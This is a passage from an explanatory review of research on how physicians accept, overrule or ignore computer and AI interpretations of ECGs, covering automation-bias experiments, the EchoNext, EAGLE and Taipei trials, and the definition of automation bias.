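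The fellows could have refuted the wrong proposals by checking the paper tracings they had. One tracing, for example, showed an acute heart attack together with right bundle branch block, a delay in activating the right ventricle. The team classed the answer "right bundle branch block" as dangerously incorrect because it is true but leaves out the heart attack. A reader could have avoided that answer by checking the ST segments in the leads that face the side of the heart.

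The fellows' confidence was a poor guide to whether their readings were right. They rated it from 1 to 10, and without a proposal, its correlation with the quality of the reading was 0.21 in both groups (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With a wrong proposal, the correlation fell to 0.12 among the cardiology fellows and 0.15 among the others.

All of these fellows were early in their careers, so the experiment doesn't show how senior cardiologists would have done. A study of mammograms suggests that experience only partly protects readers against wrong suggestions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

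### A changed treatment without a changed reading

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, studied treatment as well as diagnosis. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a brief case, took a handout from a concealed stack, interpreted the ECG on it, and chose a treatment. Every handout had the same ECG, but some also had a false computer reading of acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The others had no computer reading.

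The computer's false reading had no detectable effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG (p = 0.62). But 30% of those who received it recommended revascularization, a procedure to open or bypass blocked coronary arteries, compared with 10% of those who did not. Even among residents who thought the tracing showed ischemia, 54% of those who received the false reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not.

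These residents may have treated the computer's reading as a second opinion. A resident who suspects ischemia but isn't sure might hesitate to recommend an invasive procedure, and a printed reading that agrees could remove the hesitation. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the resident and the computer read the same tracing. Some residents may instead have not wanted to be responsible for ignoring a printed warning. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

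The result means that a physician can look at the tracing and still be misled by a wrong statement. These residents read the ECG and could have checked the ST segments and T waves for signs of ischemia, but the statement seems to have affected how much weight they gave their own reading when they chose a treatment. Southern and Arnsten conclude that studies of physicians' interpretations alone will underestimate the effect of wrong computer readings. That applies to the Minneapolis and Brno experiments, which recorded diagnoses but not treatments.

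The trial was small and used a single ECG. With 105 residents, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in how they read the tracing. The comparison among residents who saw ischemia only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it groups residents by a reading they made after seeing the statement. The threefold difference in recommendations is stronger evidence than the finding of no effect on interpretation.

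### Wrong atrial fibrillation statements in practice

Physicians in an experiment know that nobody will be treated based on their answers. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) studied real patients instead. They reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that the software had labeled atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients.

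For 92 of those 382 patients (24%), the physician who ordered the ECG did not correct the label. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. In 43 patients, the mistake led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation. That diagnosis is hard to overturn because a normal tracing at the next visit is what a physician would expect between episodes.

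Secondary accounts of this study differ from the original. Bittencourt (2025), in the editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, writes that physicians left more than two-thirds of the wrong labels uncorrected and that a third of the cases led to inappropriate drug treatment. In the original paper, of the patients with a wrong label, 24% had it left uncorrected and 10% received inappropriate drug treatment because of it. The study is therefore evidence that physicians' checking usually works, but also that it sometimes fails.

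*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter in a Swedish primary health care setting* applied the same approach to all the ECGs that primary care clinics in one region recorded. It included atrial flutter, which the software got wrong more often than fibrillation.

| | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom the software labeled with the arrhythmia | 1,085 | 988 |
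| Patients with a wrong label | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Patients whose wrong label the physician left in place | 92 (24% of the 382) | 36 (40% of the 89) |
| Patients who received inappropriate drugs | 39 | 12 (anticoagulants) |

The Swedish software was wrong for far fewer patients, but the physicians caught a smaller share of its mistakes. These figures fit Bittencourt's argument that more accurate software may increase automation bias because people come to depend on it. It could also be that primary care physicians read ECGs less well than the physicians in Bogun's study, or that the errors that remain in better software are harder to spot. Fewer Swedish patients still received the wrong drugs, about 12 in every 1,000 labeled patients compared with 36 in every 1,000 in the older study.

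In both studies, physicians could have looked for P waves before the QRS complexes and checked whether the rhythm was irregular throughout or regular except for a few early beats. Neither study had a comparison group without computer labels, so some physicians might have mistaken the rhythm for atrial fibrillation even without the label.

Both studies also started from positive labels, so they could not count the patients whose arrhythmia the software missed. This also makes a wrong "normal" harder to study. *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL* describes a survey of physicians at four hospitals that used a tracing the computer had read as normal, although the T wave in aVL was inverted. The inversion was visible, and the physicians had five minutes to look at the tracing. But they all received the computer's reading, so the survey can't show how many would have noticed the inversion without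 that reading.

The largest recent record of physicians' corrections comes from Los Angeles, where Chiu and colleagues compared the software's reports with the final versions. Physicians deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. They changed 42.2% of all reports in 2011 and 2012 and 18.4% in 2023, though the share rose and fell in between.

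Newer versions of the software may explain much of that decline, but it would also appear if the software had stayed the same and physicians had started to check less carefully. Chiu's team had no independent reading of the tracings, so they can't distinguish correct reports that physicians confirmed from wrong ones that physicians overlooked. The same problem affects their comparison by experience. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The least experienced group may have deferred too much to the software, or the middle group may have made more stylistic edits, since any change to the text counted.

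### Why computer readings still help on average

In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) tested 892 people, including physicians, nurses and medical students. The participants read 30 ECGs, each with a short clinical statement, then read the same 30 in a new order with the computer's report added.

With the software's report, accuracy rose by 15.1% and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Accuracy rose in every professional group, with gains ranging from 10.9% for cardiology fellows to 19.9% for medical students. GE HealthCare, which sells such software, states in *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?* that the software was rule-based and that the study included no practicing cardiologists.

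Some of the gain probably comes from practice, because everyone read first without the report and then with it. Practice would improve both speed and accuracy. Still, 15.1% is a large improvement, and it is consistent with the earlier experiments. In Brno, the fellows were more accurate overall with a single proposal than without one, even though half the proposals were wrong.

The regression in Novotny and colleagues' paper gives a rough idea of how both findings can be true. Compared with a wrong proposal, the odds of a correct reading (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.40 times as high with no proposal and 10.87 times as high with a correct one. A reader who is right half the time without a proposal would therefore be right about 89% of the time with a correct one and 42% of the time with a wrong one.

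Suppose this reader gets 100 tracings, and the software is right about 80 of them:

| | Read alone | Read with the software's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tracings with a correct statement | 40 right | 71 right |
| 20 tracings with a wrong statement | 10 right | 8 right |
| All 100 | 50 right | 79 right |

The reader does much better overall but slightly worse when the software is wrong. The true loss is probably larger than two readings, because the regression also adjusts for confidence, and wrong proposals tended to lower confidence.

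In the same example, a person who copied every statement without looking at the tracing would get 80 right, so a higher average doesn't prove that anyone checked. To show whether readers catch the software's mistakes, researchers have to report accuracy separately for correct and wrong statements. The published summary of Kashou's study gives only the combined figure.

Physicians can also reject correct statements. In *Tell Me or Show Me?* (2025), Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues tested 23 physicians at a German university hospital. The physicians believed that the diagnostic support they received came from a very good but imperfect algorithm, although it was always correct. They scored 56% on tracings alone and only 80% when the correct diagnosis was printed beside the tracings. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that some physicians didn't believe the diagnosis because they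 couldn't find the relevant part of the tracing.

Highlighting the relevant segments of the tracing didn't clearly help the physicians. When colored markings replaced the written diagnosis, they spent 50% of their viewing time on those segments, up from 31%, but their score of 66% was not significantly better than with the bare tracing. They still had to know what the segments meant.

### One diagnosis or several

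The Brno fellows did well when they could choose from four proposals. Novotny and colleagues think a single diagnosis anchors the reader, while several encourage more deliberate comparison. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the round with four proposals always came last, when the fellows were reading the tracings for the third time. The fellows also had to pick from a list that always contained the right answer, which real software can't guarantee.

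Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, tested the idea with 62 cardiologists, who received simulated AI advice that gave either one diagnosis or a set of possible ones. The cardiologists who received sets were more accurate, by about half a standard deviation in complex cases and about two-thirds of one among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. A set makes the cardiologist return to the tracing to decide which diagnosis fits, but this works only if the tracing contains the features that distinguish the diagnoses.

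### The tracing as the standard of truth

In most of these studies, researchers judged readers' answers against those of experts who had read the same tracing. Novotny's team used the consensus of three experienced cardiologists, and Bogun's team reread the ECGs. *Painting the black box white* (2022), an experiment with simulated AI advice that was right 70% of the time, took its correct diagnoses from ECG Wave-Maven, a set of ECG cases with reference answers. Hillson's trial is a partial exception because it used the clinical diagnosis from the original visit, when the physicians may have known more than the tracing showed.

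Expert readings can be wrong. If three cardiologists agree on a mistake, a fellow who rejects it gets marked wrong. But the readings are independent of the software's statement, and anyone who doubts them can go back to the tracing and argue about a particular wave.

Some study designs can show when a reader goes wrong. In one group of *Painting the black box white*, readers recorded a diagnosis before they saw the advice and could then revise it. A reader who changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one has abandoned a finding they had already seen on the tracing. When a physician leaves a wrong "atrial fibrillation" in the record, the record also contains the tracing, where a P wave before each QRS complex is evidence against it.

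## What physicians do with results they cannot check

A physician who can't check a low-ejection-fraction output on the tracing has to accept it, dismiss it or order an echocardiogram. Researchers have studied these choices in an experiment with 13 cardiologists and in randomized trials covering more than 50,000 patients.

Physicians usually acted on fewer outputs than the models' accuracy seemed to justify. In some cases they relied on the models too little, but in others they had good reason not to act on an alert, such as a patient's terminal illness or a heart condition they already knew about.

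### Thirteen cardiologists and EchoNext

EchoNext is the network that flagged the man in Queens who later received a heart transplant. Poterucha and colleagues compared it with 13 cardiologists in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, the cardiologists did 3,200 ECG reviews, half with the model's help, and judged whether the patient had structural heart disease. They were right 64% of the time without help and 69% with it. EchoNext alone was right 77% of the time.

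Some accounts misreport these figures. NewYork-Presbyterian describes them as the percentage of heart problems identified, but they are accuracies, which also count healthy patients whom the reader correctly cleared. AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025) gives the model an accuracy of 77.3% and a sensitivity, the percentage of heart problems identified, of 72.6%. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* reports the 3,200 reviews as 3,200 ECGs, although several cardiologists can review the same tracing.

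If the cardiologists had copied the model's answer every time, their accuracy would have risen by 13 percentage points. It rose by 5, about two-fifths as much.

Cardiologists could have achieved that gain in very different ways. If their unaided mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would disagree with the model about 42 times in 100 reviews, and the model would be right in 28 of those cases. Cardiologists who couldn't tell the model's good answers from its bad ones might switch to the model's answer in two of every five disagreements, chosen at random. They would correct about 11 mistakes and make about 6 new ones, for a gain of 5. Cardiologists who could tell, but were far too reluctant to act on it, would gain the same amount if they switched only five times and were right each time.

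If accuracy is the standard, the cardiologists relied on the model too little in both cases. Readers who end up 8 points below the model must have overruled its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. With the model's help, the cardiologists had a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 72.4%, compared with 72.6% and 80.7% for the model alone. They missed more disease and raised more false alarms than the model alone, so caution doesn't explain the gap. Poterucha's team wrote that the result "warrants further exploration".

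The experiment differed from a clinic in several ways. The cardiologists had no medical history and could not examine the patient, as the Spanish website ICNS points out. They also could not order a scan, the obvious step when a model and a cardiologist disagree. Judging by the published figures, about 42% of the tracings came from people with structural heart disease, far more than in routine screening. A cardiologist who knew nothing about the model's track record would also have had little reason to defer to it.

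The question about "structural heart disease" was also unusual. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease* lists the conditions that counted: an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a thickened heart wall, a weak right ventricle, high pressure in the lung arteries, moderate or severe valve disease, or a sizeable collection of fluid around the heart. Cardiologists don't normally give one yes-or-no answer about all of these from a tracing, and Elias, who led EchoNext's development, says medical schools taught him and his colleagues that it couldn't be done.

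The model's performance varied across these diseases. AJMC reports an AUC of about 0.90 for a weak left or right ventricle, but only 0.77 for wall thickness and 0.78 for a leaking aortic valve. A cardiologist who sees a positive result for the whole group can't tell whether it comes from a disease the model detects well or one it detects poorly.

### People and AI in other experiments

The cardiologists' result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

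Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research group ran the same experiment with several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it at identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

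The cardiologists reading for structural heart disease, like the people reading hotel reviews, were worse at the task than the AI. But the hotel-review participants gained 14 of the 18 points available, nearly four-fifths, while the cardiologists gained about two-fifths. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the results suggest that expertise doesn't protect people from underusing a model and may make them more inclined to overrule it.

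In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their earlier analysis by having AI agents find and analyze newer experiments that used only generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern isn't a quirk of one set of experiments. However, the update doesn't cover networks like EchoNext, which aren't generative.

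Neither analysis reports separate results for tasks in which people could check the AI's answer, although Fok and Weld consider this ability to check decisive. Both analyses also measure performance on the task itself, whereas a physician in a clinic can postpone her answer until she has more evidence.

### EAGLE: alerts in primary care

The EAGLE trial (Yao and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*) tested what clinicians do when they have that choice. It randomly assigned 120 primary care teams in Minnesota and Wisconsin to receive the outputs of the Mayo Clinic's neural network or to provide usual care. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG as part of routine care. About 6% had a positive output.

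Clinicians on the teams with access received an email suggesting an echocardiogram when the output was positive. They received reminders if they neither ordered one nor explained why not.

Within 90 days, 2.1% of the patients in these teams had a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less, compared with 1.6% under usual care. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports this as five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Only about three of the five were in patients with positive outputs. The other two were in patients with negative outputs, which gave clinicians no reason to order a scan, so chance or differences between the teams may have contributed to the increase.

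The network analyzed the ECGs in both groups, so Yao and colleagues could compare patients whose clinicians knew about a positive output with similar patients whose clinicians did not. When clinicians knew, 49.6% of patients had an echocardiogram, compared with 38.1% under usual care. Knowing the output therefore changed the decision for fewer than one in five of the patients who would otherwise have gone without a scan.

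The additional scans were worthwhile. For every 100 patients with a positive output, clinicians who knew about it ordered between 11 and 12 more echocardiograms and made 5 more diagnoses than those providing usual care. About 43% of the extra scans therefore led to a diagnosis, slightly more than the 38% under usual care. If clinicians had followed the alerts indiscriminately, the extra scans would probably have found disease less often than the ones they would have ordered anyway.

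Half the patients with a positive output still had no scan. If they were as likely to have a low ejection fraction as the patients who were scanned, about 40%, scanning them would have been justified even if a missed case were only about one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Their likelihood was probably lower, because clinicians tend to scan the patients who worry them most. But even if it was only about 10%, scanning them would have been justified if a missed case were at least nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan. On accuracy alone, clinicians seem to have relied on the outputs too little, though whether that was a mistake depends on why they didn't order the scans.

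### Clinicians who followed the alerts and clinicians who did not

Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, compared clinicians who often followed the recommendation with those who seldom did. According to Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool are more likely to diagnose left ventricular dysfunction*, the analysis covered 165 clinicians who received outputs, and those who often followed the recommendation were twice as likely as the others to diagnose a low ejection fraction.

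Rushlow said he hadn't expected a full doubling. But some increase was almost inevitable, because clinicians need an echocardiogram to make the diagnosis, and the frequent followers were by definition those who ordered more echocardiograms. The finding doesn't show how many patients benefited from the additional diagnoses or how many had an unnecessary scan.

The frequent followers tended to have less experience with medically complex patients. Age, sex, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference. Fierce Biotech's *Mayo Clinic AI study finds early adopters catch more heart disease* reports that the frequent followers were more often nurse practitioners and physician assistants than physicians.

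The analysis can't show whether less expert clinicians defer more to software, because patients were not randomly assigned to clinicians. Clinicians who look after complex patients also have more patients with known heart disease, a recent echocardiogram or a more urgent illness. They would look like reluctant users even if they made sensible decisions as often as other clinicians.

### What the clinicians knew about the patient

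For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) held focus groups and interviews with 29 clinicians from the five EAGLE teams that had followed the recommendations most and the five that had followed them least. All the clinicians had received at least one positive output. Neither they nor the interviewers knew which of the two groups a team belonged to.

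The clinicians rarely opened the full AI report in the patient's record. They judged the alert mainly by what they already knew about the patient. One clinician had received three alerts, including one for a patient with end-stage liver failure, and knew at once that this alert "wasn't gonna be valid". The clinician then wondered whether it might be correct after all.

An output can be correct and still not call for a scan. A patient's terminal liver disease is little evidence of how well the heart pumps, but it means the patient has less to gain from the diagnosis, so missing it does less harm. A clinician can reasonably decide against a scan for this patient, and also for one who had a normal echocardiogram last week, but only the echocardiogram is evidence against the model's output.

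Another clinician didn't distinguish useless alerts from incorrect ones. After several alerts about patients with known heart disease, this clinician said the alerts made no sense and "started almost disregarding" them. Those alerts were useless, but they may well have been correct, so they gave the clinician no reason to think that a later alert about a patient with no known heart disease would be wrong. This is the clearest sign in the interviews that a clinician relied too little on the system, and a system that didn't send alerts about known disease might have prevented it.

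Cost also concerned the clinicians. One described having to tell a patient that the echocardiogram was normal and had cost several thousand dollars. Others worried that extra scans would delay scans for patients who needed them more urgently, or doubted that treating people without symptoms would help them. For these reasons, a clinician could set a higher threshold for ordering a scan even while believing that the model is accurate.

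Other obstacles had nothing to do with judgment. The emails arrived outside the medical record and often outside a visit, so following one up could mean an extra half-hour phone call. The primary care clinician received the alert even if an emergency department had ordered the ECG, and some clinicians didn't know whether they were supposed to act. A patient could go without a scan because two clinicians each expected the other to order it, without either deciding whether it was needed.

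The clinicians also found the outputs hard to explain to patients. One didn't want to call a patient unexpectedly and raise the possibility of heart failure "because a computer said so". Others were grateful for the help, and one said they would have missed the diagnosis without it.

Barry and colleagues found no prominent differences in themes between the teams that followed the alerts most and those that followed them least. Clinicians with similar concerns had acted very differently, which makes it harder to explain the gap by saying that only one group understood the tool. But with 29 participants, who were recalling decisions from months earlier, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

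### The same kind of alert in hospital

Hospital physicians responded differently. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomized 13,631 inpatients in Taipei whose physicians were not cardiologists. When the network rated a patient in the alert group as high-risk, a warning appeared on the physician's screen.

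| | EAGLE, usual care | EAGLE, with outputs | Taipei, usual care | Taipei, with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients: echocardiogram | 18.2% | 19.2% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| All patients: new diagnosis | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Positive output: echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
| Positive output: new diagnosis | 14.5% | 19.5% | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Diagnoses per 100 scans after a positive output | 38 | 39 | 20 | 34 |

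(Both trials counted an ejection fraction of 50% or less, within 90 days in EAGLE and 30 days in Taipei. The EAGLE figures in the last row assume that every diagnosis followed a scan.)

In Taipei, the alerts led to more diagnoses without more echocardiograms. Among high-risk patients, physicians who received alerts scanned a slightly smaller share than physicians who did not, but a much larger share of their scans showed a low ejection fraction.

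This is hard to explain, because every high-risk patient triggered a warning, so the warning didn't help a physician choose among them. Tsai and colleagues think the alerts prompted a more careful assessment, often with a cardiologist. Physicians consulted a cardiologist for 29.3% of the high-risk patients with alerts and 23.5% of those without.

Consultations can't be the whole explanation. Among high-risk patients who never saw a cardiologist, 32% of the scans in the alert group showed a low ejection fraction, compared with 18% in the other group. So either physicians also chose better whom to scan without a cardiologist's help, or the difference was due to chance. The mechanism remains uncertain because the researchers looked at consultations only after seeing the main results, and comparing only patients who had scans loses the benefit of randomization.

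If the explanation is right, the Taipei physicians weighed the alerts sensibly. They treated an alert as a reason to reassess the patient, then scanned those who still seemed likely to have a weak heart. But they left 63% of the flagged patients unscanned, and some of those patients may have had an undetected low ejection fraction.

The trial has another weakness. The researchers had registered a different main outcome, an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days, and planned to include 84,000 patients. They updated the registry in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients had their ECGs. The change matters because the additional diagnoses were all of milder disease. Among high-risk patients, physicians found 64 ejection fractions between 31% and 50% with alerts and 33 without. They found 15 ejection fractions of 30% or less with alerts and 17 without.

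*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither trial was designed to show whether patients benefited. The Taipei team did record deaths within 30 days and found no significant difference.

### Alerts about the risk of death

Another Taiwanese trial did find fewer deaths, using an AI output that is even harder to check. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues tested a network that identifies hospital patients at high risk of dying, in a trial of 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. That is about one fewer death per 140 patients, although the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.70 to 0.99) only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect.

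A physician who receives such an alert can't order a scan to check it, because the alert doesn't name a disease. The physicians gave more intensive care to the patients the network flagged. Most of the reduction in deaths was in this high-risk group, where the hazard ratio was 0.69.

These physicians seem to have relied on outputs without verifying them, and their patients did better on average. This could work partly because closer observation is useful even if nobody knows what is wrong. A nurse who checks a patient more often may notice a falling blood pressure unrelated to whatever the network detected on the tracing. Responding to an unverified output with a dangerous drug would be much riskier.

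Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. The most dramatic figure needs particular caution. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but the confidence interval runs from a 44% reduction to a 99% reduction, which suggests that the number of these deaths was small. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system. The result is still a strong objection to the idea that physicians should never act on an output they can't check.

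### A trial that stopped early

EAGLE took place within the health system that had developed the network, so its clinicians may have been unusually willing or unusually reluctant to use it. The AIM ECG-AI trial could have shown how clinicians elsewhere respond. Anumana, which sells the product based on the Mayo network, planned to randomize groups of primary care clinicians and general cardiologists. Biotech Hunter's copy of the registry entry, *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, lists Duke Health and the University of Texas Southwestern alongside three Mayo Clinic sites. The clinicians would open the output through a link in the patient's record and combine it with what they knew about the patient's risk.

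The trial began in June 2024 and ended in May 2025. Biotech Hunter and ClinicalTrials.Veeva list it as terminated with 11,610 participants, less than a quarter of the 50,198 target in an older listing on the trial-recruitment site Power. The registry copies give no results and no reason for the termination. Companies stop trials for many reasons, including money and slow recruitment, so the termination isn't evidence that clinicians ignored the outputs or that the product failed. It leaves EAGLE as the main evidence on how primary care clinicians use this network.

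### Cardiologists who disagreed with AI readings of a stress test

The trials show how often physicians followed an output, but not what they do when they have already concluded the opposite. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) examines such disagreements in stress echocardiography. In this test, a cardiologist compares ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under stress from exercise or a drug, looking for parts of the heart wall that move poorly because of narrowed coronary arteries. The program EchoGo Pro analyzes the same images and rates the patient's risk as high or low.

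Mahdavi and colleagues used data from 854 patients in a British trial. The cardiologist and the program agreed in 60% of cases and disagreed in 13%. In almost all the rest, the program had rejected the images as too poor to analyze.

Most of the agreement concerned patients who seemed healthy. The cardiologists found signs of disease in 115 patients whose images the program could analyze, and the program rated 77 of them as low-risk. It rated 74 patients as high-risk, and the cardiologists found no sign of disease in 36 of them. Of the 151 patients flagged by the cardiologists or the program, only 38 were flagged by both. The analysis doesn't include an independent test of who was right, so it can't show whether the cardiologists should have deferred to the program more often.

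The team also surveyed 61 British cardiologists about AI tools in general. It asked how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to ignore a contrary AI result and do nothing further. The average answer was 69% if the cardiologist had diagnosed coronary disease and 65% if the AI had. In their written answers, the cardiologists most often said they would order more tests. Many would ask a colleague or go back through the patient's records, and a few would do nothing.

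Cardiologists who had more confidence in AI tools needed to be surer of their own diagnosis of disease before they would ignore an AI result that contradicted it. Each additional point on a five-point scale of confidence in AI was associated with a required confidence about 8 percentage points higher. This is reasonable if their confidence in the tools is justified, but it would be a problem if that confidence came from marketing.

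Ordering another test makes sense when the test is cheap, safe and more accurate than either the physician's or the program's reading. But if physicians order one every time they disagree with the program, a program with many false alarms can cause a lot of unnecessary testing even if no one believes its results. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in false positives would cause about 610 unnecessary investigations a year in Britain, at a cost of roughly £1.4 million.

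The survey recorded what cardiologists said they would do, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are when busy. The cardiologists could also look at the moving images from a stress echocardiogram again and reconsider, so the test is more like an old ECG statement than an AI output for low ejection fraction.

### EchoNext reaches many more clinicians

Until recently, few clinicians outside research projects had to make these decisions, but that is changing quickly. On June 8, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared EchoNext for adults without pacemakers. Elias's company, Pathway Labs, then released it through OpenEvidence, an AI platform that the company says over half of US clinicians use regularly. TechTarget puts the figure at nearly two-thirds of US physicians. Many of them may never submit an ECG, but far more could do so than took part in any of the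 trials.

The FDA (2026) clearance covers a positive or negative result for structural heart disease and six more specific labels, such as low ejection fraction and aortic stenosis (a narrowed aortic valve). In the company's validation study of 102,219 patients, 61.6% of the positive results for structural heart disease were correct. The specific labels were correct much less often, at 34.8% for low ejection fraction and 11.8% for aortic stenosis. A label of "aortic stenosis" is therefore far more likely to be wrong than one of "structural heart disease", but a physician may find it more convincing because it is more specific.

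Clinicians also receive the output differently now. In EAGLE, the network analyzed every eligible ECG and alerted the clinician. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, clinicians on OpenEvidence submit an ECG themselves and receive a prediction. This avoids the unwanted emails that irritated the EAGLE clinicians, and the result arrives when the clinician is already thinking about the patient.

But a clinician is most likely to submit the ECG of a patient she is already worried about. When NewYork-Presbyterian ran EchoNext in the background for eight months without telling physicians the results, 55% of the high-risk patients had their first echocardiogram within a year anyway. The model could help most with the other 45%, but their physicians may have seen no reason to order a scan or to submit the ECG.

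A clinician who submits a tracing to EchoNext may take a negative result as reassurance. Under the FDA clearance, EchoNext's results are not meant to rule out the need for follow-up. In the validation study, the model missed about a quarter of the patients with structural heart disease, and 15.4% of patients with a negative result had the disease. All patients in the study had an echocardiogram as part of their care, so that percentage would probably be lower in a general clinic. A physician who suspects heart failure in a breathless patient but cancels the echocardiogram because of a negative result is relying on EchoNext too much.

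## Whether automation bias is still the right concept

A physician who cancels an echocardiogram because EchoNext gave a negative result relies on the software too much. It is less clear whether she shows automation bias, because researchers developed that concept largely by studying pilots, who could usually have caught the machine's mistake by checking another instrument.

### Three conditions for automation bias

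In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues defined automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the full definition, which includes the resulting errors of omission and commission.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment by Mosier's team. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

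The pilots' error met three conditions:

1. The output was wrong.
2. Information that would have revealed the mistake was available.
3. The pilots did not look for that information, or did not use it.

In some of these experiments, participants could check the automation against information that was always correct. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes simulated flights in which students had to respond to gauges and to marked points on a map. Some students had a monitoring aid that prompted them, and the researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for those without it. The aid also gave six false instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

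Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias partly by the information available to the user. On their account, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may show automation bias if the flight instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* is narrower and counts a commission error only when the clinician already has the contradictory information.

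When an AI's output about low ejection fraction is wrong, the tracing offers at most clues to the error. Even a trained cardiologist's disagreement is too weak a reason to dismiss a positive output.

The information may exist elsewhere, though. The patient's symptoms may not fit the output, or the record may contain a recent echocardiogram. Jovchevski and colleagues require that someone with the right expertise could recognize the contradiction with enough thought, and that finding it wouldn't be unreasonably burdensome. Last week's scan in the same hospital's record meets this standard, but a scan that the physician could get only by phoning three other hospitals during a ten-minute visit probably doesn't.

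A scan that nobody has done yet is harder to classify. It has no result, so it can't contradict the output when the physician makes the decision. Mosier and Skitka's definition, though, refers to seeking information, and physicians usually do that by ordering a test. The definition was clear enough for cockpits, where the gauges already showed the answer, but it doesn't establish whether a physician who fails to order a test shows automation bias.

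### Hard checks and impossible checks

One way to extend the concept is to treat an impossible check as the most extreme case of a difficult one. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and rated how hard it was to check the machine's output in each task. They also found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones that were demanding to check, although many researchers had believed it occurred only when people had several tasks at once.

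Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, describe verification complexity as the number of steps a person needs to check an output, including acquiring, transforming and interpreting information. By that measure, checking the voltage statement for left ventricular hypertrophy takes about four steps. The physician measures two waves, adds them and compares the sum with the limit for the patient's age.

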